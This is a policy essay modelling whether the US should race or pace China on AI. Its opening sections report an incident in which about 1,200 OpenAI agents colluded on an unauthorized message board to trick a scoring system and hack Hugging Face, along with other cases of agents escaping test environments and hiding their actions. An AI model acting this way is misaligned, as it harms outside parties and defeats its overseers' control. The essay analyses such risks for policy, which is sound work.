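In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them unsolvable, and about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat. They divided up the work, tried to trick the automated scoring system, and attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort. Some agents accepted failure on their own task to help the group.

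The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted the investigators to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, though the hacking went on for two months, and let them into its offices for only a few days. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacks, because people could not have read all the records in time. METR's chief scientist called the model "very credulous", since the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed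 it. These limits make the account more likely to omit misbehavior than to exaggerate it.

OpenAI was not the only company with this problem. In May 2026 METR had published a report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many agents ran without incident. The incidents also don't show that American labs are worse than Chinese ones, which disclose much less.

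Amodei acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could have caused a catastrophe, which is why he warned about the next 6 to 12 months. He also said that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

This inference assumes that agents will become more capable faster than companies can correct their behavior. OpenAI said it had slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring, which might be enough to break the pattern. The agents were also working on hacking problems, so their behavior may not carry over to ordinary work. But companies train and test all their agents against scores, and an agent can try to cheat on any of them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared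 with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far things had moved, not the chance of a takeover, but she was also unsure that another warning would come in time.

In the earlier expected-value model, a is the chance that an American lead ends in catastrophe. These incidents make it hard to assume that a is tiny, though they do not give a value for it. They also happened while American companies were racing one another. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of unregulated companies competing for market share and investors' money as a recipe for the worst outcomes. If he is right, some of the danger comes from domestic competition, and Washington could reduce it by regulating all the companies at once.

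### The critics' arguments

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's entente strategy in 2024 by calling the competition to build AGI a "suicide race". He argues that nobody knows how to control AGI, that it may arrive before anyone finds out, and that both countries would then lose. If he is right, a and c, the chance that a Chinese lead ends in catastrophe, are both close to 1, and it makes little difference who gets there first.

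Tegmark's argument is weakest where it moves from the lack of a proven method for controlling AGI to near-certain failure. He wants developers to show numerical limits on the risk before they build AGI, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Without such limits the risk is unknown, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that the risk is close to 100 percent. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is much more likely than extinction might still want to race. Tegmark replies that building AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it would be crazy even then, because both countries could keep improving AI that they can control and keep deterring each other with nuclear weapons. That alternative works only if China also stops short of AGI.

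Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the racing advocates' own assumptions make a race self-defeating. Those assumptions are that superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country in such a race would face three dangers in turn: war with a rival, loss of control of its own system, and the end of its democracy at the hands of whoever controls the system.

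They argue that a rival has good reason to attack a project that would leave it defenseless. The United States could avoid an attack in only three ways. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. Washington might keep the project secret, but the huge data centers it requires would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

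According to the argument about loss of control, a country seeking a decisive advantage would need a system that could defeat other countries' armies and their AI. If rivals are not far behind, its AI would have to improve extremely quickly, perhaps by redesigning itself. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that work on one generation may fail on a much more capable one. A system that could defeat every army would also be a mortal threat to its builder if it escaped control.

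This is a good reason to expect more danger when the prize is bigger. But Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and claim only that it is much more likely if superintelligence would be decisive. They then conclude that the probability is high. Their argument does not establish that, because a risk could rise from 1 percent to 5 percent and still be small enough for a government to accept. The argument is also weaker against people who want an American lead for reasons other than a decisive advantage.

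Katzke and Futerman admit that a government could rationally accept some risk from its own systems. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about survival would build, because that is the smaller risk. Chinese recklessness makes no difference here, since even a perfectly careful China would be a mortal threat. Racing would become a mistake if the American risk rose above 20 percent.

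Katzke and Futerman still expect cooperation to be possible, because they too see the race as a stag hunt. In their version, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 11 percent. The earlier model, with its invented figures, required a 74 percent chance that Beijing would match an American slowdown. The difference comes from how bad a race is. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs make a mutual race only slightly better than being the one country that held back, so there is little to lose by trying cooperation. They also assume that Beijing dreads a race as much as Washington does. Their case against racing does not need that assumption, but their hope of cooperation does.

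*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* names three dangers of a race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. Its argument about control relies on two premises: building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, and a race takes time, money and international cooperation away from safety research. Rendall and colleagues also use these premises to criticize Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety. They point out that his plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to intimidate China into a safety agreement or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It also requires Washington to want such an agreement, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

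Rendall and colleagues point out that the least cautious builder may decide the outcome, a problem they call the "unilateralist's curse". If so, their own argument faces a difficulty, because an American slowdown would remove only the American part of the danger. They answer that the United States should also share what it learns about alignment, as it did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so even a hostile government has a reason to share.

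### The model with dangerous American systems

Keep the earlier model's chances of leading, 90 percent with racing and 60 percent with pacing, and its v of 0.4, but suppose that American systems are much more dangerous. Racing leads to catastrophe half the time under an American lead (a = 0.5), and pacing reduces this to 30 percent (a = 0.3). These figures are invented too. Then

racing = 0.45 + 0.04(1 − c)

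pacing = 0.42 + 0.16(1 − c)

| Chance of catastrophe if China leads (c) | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Racing is better only if c is above 0.75. In the earlier case, someone with v at 0.4 could support racing without any opinion on how careful Chinese developers are. Now that person has to believe that a Chinese lead would have more than a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, over 1.5 times the risk from a racing America. The evidence about Chinese labs mostly concerns misuse and does not come close to showing that.

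The higher v is, the higher c must be. At v = 1, c would have to be above 0.9. Only someone who thought a safe Chinese-led world was worth less than a tenth of a safe American-led one could support racing regardless of c.

The result also depends on pacing making American systems safer. If the danger were 50 percent at either speed, racing would be better for every value of c, because slowing down would give up part of the lead without reducing the danger. With c at 0.5, pacing is better only if it reduces the American danger from 50 percent to below 35 percent. So evidence that American systems are dangerous supports slowing down only if the extra time would make them safer, as Amodei expects.

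### If every builder can cause a catastrophe

So far, only the leading country could cause a catastrophe. But as noted earlier, c drops out of the comparison if Chinese labs would build the same dangerous systems whoever leads. An American lab that had fallen behind could also lose control of its own. Let a now be the chance that American systems cause a catastrophe and c the chance that Chinese systems do, whichever country leads. If the two chances are independent, the value of a policy is

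value = (1 − a)(1 − c)[L + (1 − L)v]

The first two terms together give the chance that neither country causes a catastrophe. The term in brackets is the average value of a surviving world, and L is still the chance that America leads.

With the high-risk figures, racing is worth 0.47(1 − c) and pacing is worth 0.532(1 − c), so pacing is better unless Chinese labs are certain to cause a disaster.

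With the original low-risk figures, racing is worth 0.846(1 − c) and pacing 0.722(1 − c), so racing is better whatever Beijing thinks. With v at 0.4, pacing can be better only if racing makes American systems at least 19 percent likely to cause a catastrophe. Below that level, even if pacing removed all the danger, it would not make up for the smaller chance of leading.

If every builder is dangerous, the choice depends on how much safer pacing would make American systems, how much of its lead America would lose, and how bad a Chinese-led world would be. Chinese recklessness matters only if American policy changes it. Suppose c is 30 percent while America races. If pacing raised c above about 38 percent, perhaps because Chinese labs got closer to the frontier and lost the early warning they get from American mistakes, racing would be better even with the high-risk figures. If pacing lowered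 c, the case for pacing would get stronger.

Lowering c directly could matter more than the choice of speed. With the high-risk figures, switching from racing to pacing raises the expected value by 13 percent, while cutting c from 50 to 30 percent raises it by 40 percent at either speed. This supports Rendall and colleagues' proposal to share alignment research, if Chinese labs would use it.

A game-theoretic paper also counts loss of control as a cost to everyone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause, with none. They found four possible situations, depending mainly on how large the leader's advantage is and how costly both countries think a loss of control would be:

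- If the cost is very high, both countries pause.
- If the cost is low and the countries are close, both race, even if they expect the race to end badly.
- In between, each country may prefer to pause if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust.
- The leader may also pause while the country behind it races, because the leader is likely to win anyway and the other country sees a small chance to overtake it.

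If the United States is in the last situation, it should pause even though China will not. Chinese leaders could care about the risk and still race, because catching up could be worth it to them.

Roussel and colleagues measure the cost of losing control, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a loser who avoids catastrophe gets 0. On the scale used here, v equals C/(1 + C), so v = 0.4 means a C of only about 0.67. They allow C to be greater than 1 because human extinction might be far worse than losing the race, and a C above 1 puts v above 0.5.

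Their results are less reassuring for supporters of a pause than their title suggests. They think the conditions for a pause currently look limited, though they expect this to change as people worry more about losing control. They also assume that a pausing country runs no risk at all, which favors pausing. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. A third, Dung, also co-wrote two of the papers against racing, so this paper is not fully independent support for the other critics.

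### How well the replies hold up

The most common reply to the case for pacing is that China will build advanced AI anyway, but this does not address the danger from American systems themselves. The model with two dangerous builders already includes Chinese development, and pacing was still better with the high-risk figures. The reply would be stronger if an American slowdown made Chinese systems more dangerous or let China take the lead.

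A related reply is that if America stopped alone, the only change would be who causes the catastrophe. This is a strong objection to a full American halt. With v at 0.4, the outcome if American labs stopped and China led would be worth 0.4(1 − c) in the model with two dangerous builders. With the high-risk figures, that is less than either racing or pacing. Stopping alone would be better than racing only if racing made American systems more than about 57 percent likely to cause a catastrophe. The objection is much weaker against pacing if the slowdown leaves the United States ahead.

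Some advocates reply that a safe American system could protect everyone from an unsafe Chinese one. Amodei wrote in November that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. If so, an American lead reduces the danger from Chinese systems, and c matters again. If a safe American leader could stop half the catastrophes that Chinese systems would otherwise cause, then with the high-risk figures, racing would be better if c were above about 80 percent. If it could stop all of them, the threshold would be about 67 percent.

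Even perfect protection would justify racing only if Chinese development were more dangerous than American development in a race, which carries a 50 percent risk in the high-risk figures. The protection works only if the American system is safe, and racing makes that less likely. Amodei says his approach does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

The Hugging Face investigation also gives a reason to doubt such a defense. The investigators used one AI system to examine the behavior of others, and the rogue agents' reasoning often misled it. According to Mother Jones, the investigators did not notice their system lying but were not confident that they would have. The system was a tool for reading records, not a purpose-built defense, so better defensive systems may be possible. But a system that shares the flaws of the systems it watches may miss the same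 problems.

The last reply is that catastrophe is much less likely than the critics say. If American systems are quite safe, the argument for racing survives most of these objections, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys are evidence that many experts are worried, but they do not show that 15 percent is right. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review which concluded that it is hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

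Incident investigations could narrow the range. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to run the models involved and analyze their training data to find out why agents misbehave. The estimate of a should fall if they trace the misbehavior to a mistake that companies could easily correct, and rise if they trace it to ordinary training methods.

Whatever investigators find will probably change c as well as a, because American and Chinese labs build similar systems with similar methods. If advanced AI is easy to control, Chinese labs will find it easier too, and the main worry about a Chinese lead will be what Beijing would do with AI that obeys it. If control is very hard, American labs are unlikely to have solved it. Advocates who say that American AI is safe and Chinese AI is dangerous need to point to a difference in how the two countries' labs behave, rather than rely on general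 optimism or pessimism about the technology.

### What each side must believe

The next table gives the highest chance of a catastrophe from American systems at which racing is still at least as good as pacing. It uses the original model, in which only the leader can cause a catastrophe, and assumes that pacing halves the danger of an American lead but reduces the chance of leading from 90 to 60 percent.

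| Worth of a safe Chinese-led world (v) | China is perfectly safe | China is as dangerous as a racing America | c = 50% | c = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 38% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 23% | 33% | 41% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 38% |

If v is 0.4, racing is better whenever the danger from American systems is below 30 percent, and pacing is better whenever it is above 50 percent. Beliefs about Chinese recklessness affect the choice only between those two figures. If v is 1, they can affect the choice at any danger up to 50 percent.

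Mint's *'Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI'* reports that Trump insists America must not lose the race. His claim that whoever wins AI wins suggests a *v* close to zero. Someone who really held that view could justify racing at up to a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, whatever they believed about Chinese safety. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival. By dismissing safety warnings as a conspiracy, Trump avoids saying how much risk he would accept. If he also wants to tell Americans that the race is safe for them, he needs *a* to be small.

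Bessent thinks the danger comes from other countries, so he must believe that c is high and a is low. But if every builder can cause a catastrophe, a high c is a reason to race only if American leadership makes Chinese systems safer. That could happen if America writes the world's rules for AI, as he hopes, but he has also said that the Chinese will not pause.

Amodei must believe that racing is dangerous, that pacing would make American systems much safer, and that it would not give up much of the lead. The last belief is essential. He has previously put the chance that AI goes very badly as high as 25 percent, and in the table racing is still better at that level when v is 0.4. But if pacing lowered America's chance of leading only from 90 to 85 percent, pacing would be better whenever the danger of racing was above about 11 percent, whatever Chinese labs were like. Amodei's refusal to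 slow down by more than the lead fits these figures well.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. These commitments could conflict. If American systems were 50 percent likely to cause a catastrophe at any speed, and America could only race or hand the lead to China, stopping would be better only if (1 − c)v were above 0.5. Someone who put v at 0.4 would never stop. So if Amodei would want America to stop in that case, he must think a safe Chinese-led world is worth more than half as much as a safe American-led one. Stopping would be an easier decision for one company if other American companies kept the lead.

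The critics' arguments depend on different assumptions. Tegmark must assume that *a* is very high for any country that builds AGI with today's knowledge. Katzke and Futerman must assume that superintelligence would be decisive, and their alternative works only if Beijing fears a race. Rendall and colleagues must assume that a race would make both countries' systems substantially more dangerous. A critic who cares almost entirely about avoiding extinction can assume much less, since in the earlier model pacing is better at *v* = 1 unless a Chinese lead is at least twice as dangerous as American racing. But that critic must be willing to accept a world led by the Chinese Communist Party, and most of the American officials who would have to slow the race are not.

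## Which racing policies rest on which premise

The goal of beating China has led American officials to opposite policies. Early in Trump's second term, his administration promoted chip exports widely. A year later, its officials were warning that Chinese labs were catching up by stealing from American ones, and were considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands*. Other supporters of racing want to train more powerful models sooner, keep safety rules off American companies, or have the government lead a program to build AGI.

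Each racing policy depends on some claim about China, such as that it would overtake the United States if America slowed down, that its labs would be careless with the most advanced systems, or that Beijing would use a lead to dominate other countries. Someone can accept one of these claims and doubt the others, so a good case for one policy may not support another.

### Speeding up frontier training

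"If we don't have it, China's going to have it," Trump told CBS in November 2026, as quoted in Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*. That is a reason for the United States to build advanced AI, but a reason to build it sooner only if China would otherwise get there first, and either its labs would then be careless or its government would dominate others.

If Beijing feared an AI catastrophe, its labs would probably be more careful, but it could still use AI to dominate others and might still refuse to slow down. People who mainly fear Chinese power would therefore still have a case for racing, but they would have more reason to try a mutual slowdown first, because Beijing might agree to one.

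High risk from American AI systems weakens the case for training faster more than for other racing policies, because faster training leaves less time to make those systems safe. Ross Douthat, interviewing Trump, mentioned industry leaders who see a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity. Trump answered that China would have the technology, and that the risk was less real than people claim and could be managed (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*).

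Amodei shares Trump's fear of a Chinese lead. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wrote on November 30 that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but called for slowing down in the same passage. He and Trump disagree mainly about how dangerous American systems are, and that is enough for them to take opposite positions on speed.

### Rejecting or pre-empting safety rules

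Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed the industry down, but he did not conclude that the United States should do without such laws. He said that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe. He thought export controls could create that lead, although he admitted that the plan might be futile.

The objection to safety rules has to assume that the rules would slow American labs enough to lose the lead, and many rules would not. In November, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

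If American labs normally produced a new generation of models every six months, and the full wait were added to each generation, they would move at two-thirds to three-quarters of their old speed. Chinese labs that kept their pace would need 18 to 24 months to erase a six-month lead. The slowdown might be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. It would be larger if self-improving AI shortened a generation to three months, since a 90-day wait would then halve American speed.

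Trump claims a lead of at least a year. If American labs slowed to three-quarters speed and Chinese labs did not slow down, China would need at least four years to close that gap. He therefore can't easily argue that modest safety rules would soon leave America far behind.

Some objections to safety rules have nothing to do with China. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging the government to regulate them seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. He was questioning the companies' motives. The case for pre-empting state laws need not depend on China either, since companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. But a strict federal law would give them that as well as a weak one would. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

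If American systems are very dangerous, the case for rejecting rules becomes much weaker, because a law can slow every American company at once. Laffin (2026) is more fatalistic, arguing in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to* that regulation requires a shared morality America no longer has, so the realistic path is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small". If they are small, most versions of the case for racing survive, but the argument for safety rules is about large catastrophes.

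### The rules China already has

In a CBS interview, Trump accepted guardrails in principle but feared that regulating AI would leave America in "a deep second position" to a China with no such rules, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

China has had binding rules on AI since 2022, when the government began requiring companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have been responsible for what the chatbots generate. They must also pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, they are to write at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and check that it refuses at least 95 percent of a sample. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content.

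Most of these rules concern content, and the 2023 measures exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese lab could train a very powerful model and use it internally without any assessment under those measures. Trump is therefore wrong that China has no restrictions, but he would be close to right if he meant that it has no binding limits on training dangerous models.

The United States has no such national limits either. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* describes Trump's June order on AI cybersecurity as "largely toothless" and says officials were wary of undercutting the American lead. But California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge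 state AI laws like California's in court. If the department defeated SB 53, American companies would face almost no binding rules on catastrophic risk, much like their Chinese rivals.

Chinese labs have also stayed within months of the American frontier despite compulsory checks on their public services. That is some evidence that a country can require checks before release without losing its place in the race, though copying American models helped Chinese labs keep up.

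Douthat objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump replied that whatever Xi says there is law. In September Trump had told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. If he is right, Xi's view of the risk matters a great deal, because Xi could order Chinese labs to slow down. An American president who believes this should want to know Xi's view before concluding that safety rules would give China the lead.

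### Restricting chips and copying

Export controls make sense to anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would bring domination or careless development. The first reason would hold even if Chinese leaders feared catastrophe, because a cautious Beijing could still dominate others. The case for controls is stronger if American labs' own systems are very risky, because the labs would have more use for the extra time that controls would give them. Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, argues for building a lead and then using it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. The safety benefit disappears if American companies use the extra time to build faster.

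The controls also have to work. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese companies have made up some of the shortage by smuggling chips and renting them abroad.

The Commerce Department's rule of November 16 requires licenses for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and caps the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in other countries. It also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have AI chips made at foreign factories. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that the rental loophole supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power, but warns that Chinese companies might rent in Northern Virginia instead, because the rule does not cover data centers inside the United States.

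Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement and withdrawing licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from six times China's total to 12 times. Under Astral Codex Ten's rough rule that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the doubling would add about four to seven months to the American lead if Chinese labs could not copy.

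By 2030 the result would depend more on China's own factories. With strict controls, the advantage would be 17-fold if Chinese chipmaking did badly and fivefold if it did well. With a more commercial policy, it would be fivefold or threefold, respectively.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, has argued that tighter controls push China toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. His argument also assumes that Beijing would stay dependent if it could buy freely. That is doubtful, because Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips anyway.

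Measures against distillation need the fewest assumptions about Beijing. American companies would want to stop rivals from copying their products even if China were a democracy. Restricting the copying of capabilities also doesn't require keeping safety methods secret. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

### What the controls cost in trust

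Chinese leaders who fear catastrophe might accept a mutual slowdown, but not one that keeps China behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes Beijing's hostile reaction to Amodei's September plan, which paired a slowdown with chip restrictions.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also thinks China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China, and to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual pacing deal. Beijing could avoid the throttling by agreeing, whereas it would gain nothing by agreeing if the controls were meant to preserve the American lead.

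The earlier expected-value model can show how likely Beijing must be to match an American slowdown before dropping the controls makes sense. Suppose v, the value of a safe Chinese-led world, is still 0.4 and pacing halves the danger from American systems. If America slowed down and Beijing refused to match it, America's chance of leading might be 0.8 with controls and 0.6 without them. Even if the controls ruled out a match, they would be worth keeping unless Beijing was at least 66 percent likely to match without them. At v = 1, the threshold would be 50 percent.

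That calculation assumes that only the leading country can cause a catastrophe. If Chinese labs could cause one while trailing, someone with v at 1 would gain nothing from a larger American lead. Controls that made an agreement any less likely would then be a mistake, unless they also reduced the danger from Chinese systems. Controls might increase that danger, because a lab short of computing power has less to spare for safety testing.

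The Shenzhen talks went ahead despite the November rule, but Beijing might object far more to controls if it were deciding whether to slow its labs. Washington could reduce those objections by saying in advance which controls it would relax if China accepted limits that inspectors could check.

### A state-led AGI program

The USCC's 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" rests on the strongest assumptions. It makes most sense if the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, if Beijing would use that advantage to dominate others, and if American companies would not build it first without government help. Yet Anthropic wrote in May that American labs already had the best models, far more advanced chips and a "colossal capital advantage".

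If Beijing fears catastrophe, an American crash program on AI might make matters worse by provoking a Chinese one. The case for the American program would be much stronger if Beijing were already running its own in secret.

A high risk from America's own AI systems counts against a program designed for speed. If the US government ran the country's only frontier project, it could instead set a single pace, end the competition among American companies and guard the models against theft. But a single government project would also make it easier for a small group to seize power at home. The USCC proposed a program that would work through private companies.

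The original Manhattan Project shows the risk of relying on a claim about a rival. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the project continued. If Congress funds an AGI program because of China, it should decide in advance what news from China would lead it to slow the program.

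| Policy | What it must assume about Beijing | If Beijing fears catastrophe | If American systems are very dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up frontier training | It would overtake a slower America, then dominate others or be careless | Defensible if the main fear is domination and Beijing would not match a slowdown | Very hard to defend |
| Rejecting safety rules | It would overtake because of the rules, then dominate others or be careless | Weaker, because Beijing might adopt similar rules | Very hard to defend |
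| Restricting chips and copying | It would dominate others or be careless if it caught up | Still defensible, but may make an agreement less likely | Stronger, if America uses the time for safety |
| State-led AGI program | It would use a decisive advantage to dominate others | Weaker, because the program might provoke a Chinese one | Defensible only if the program sets a slower pace |
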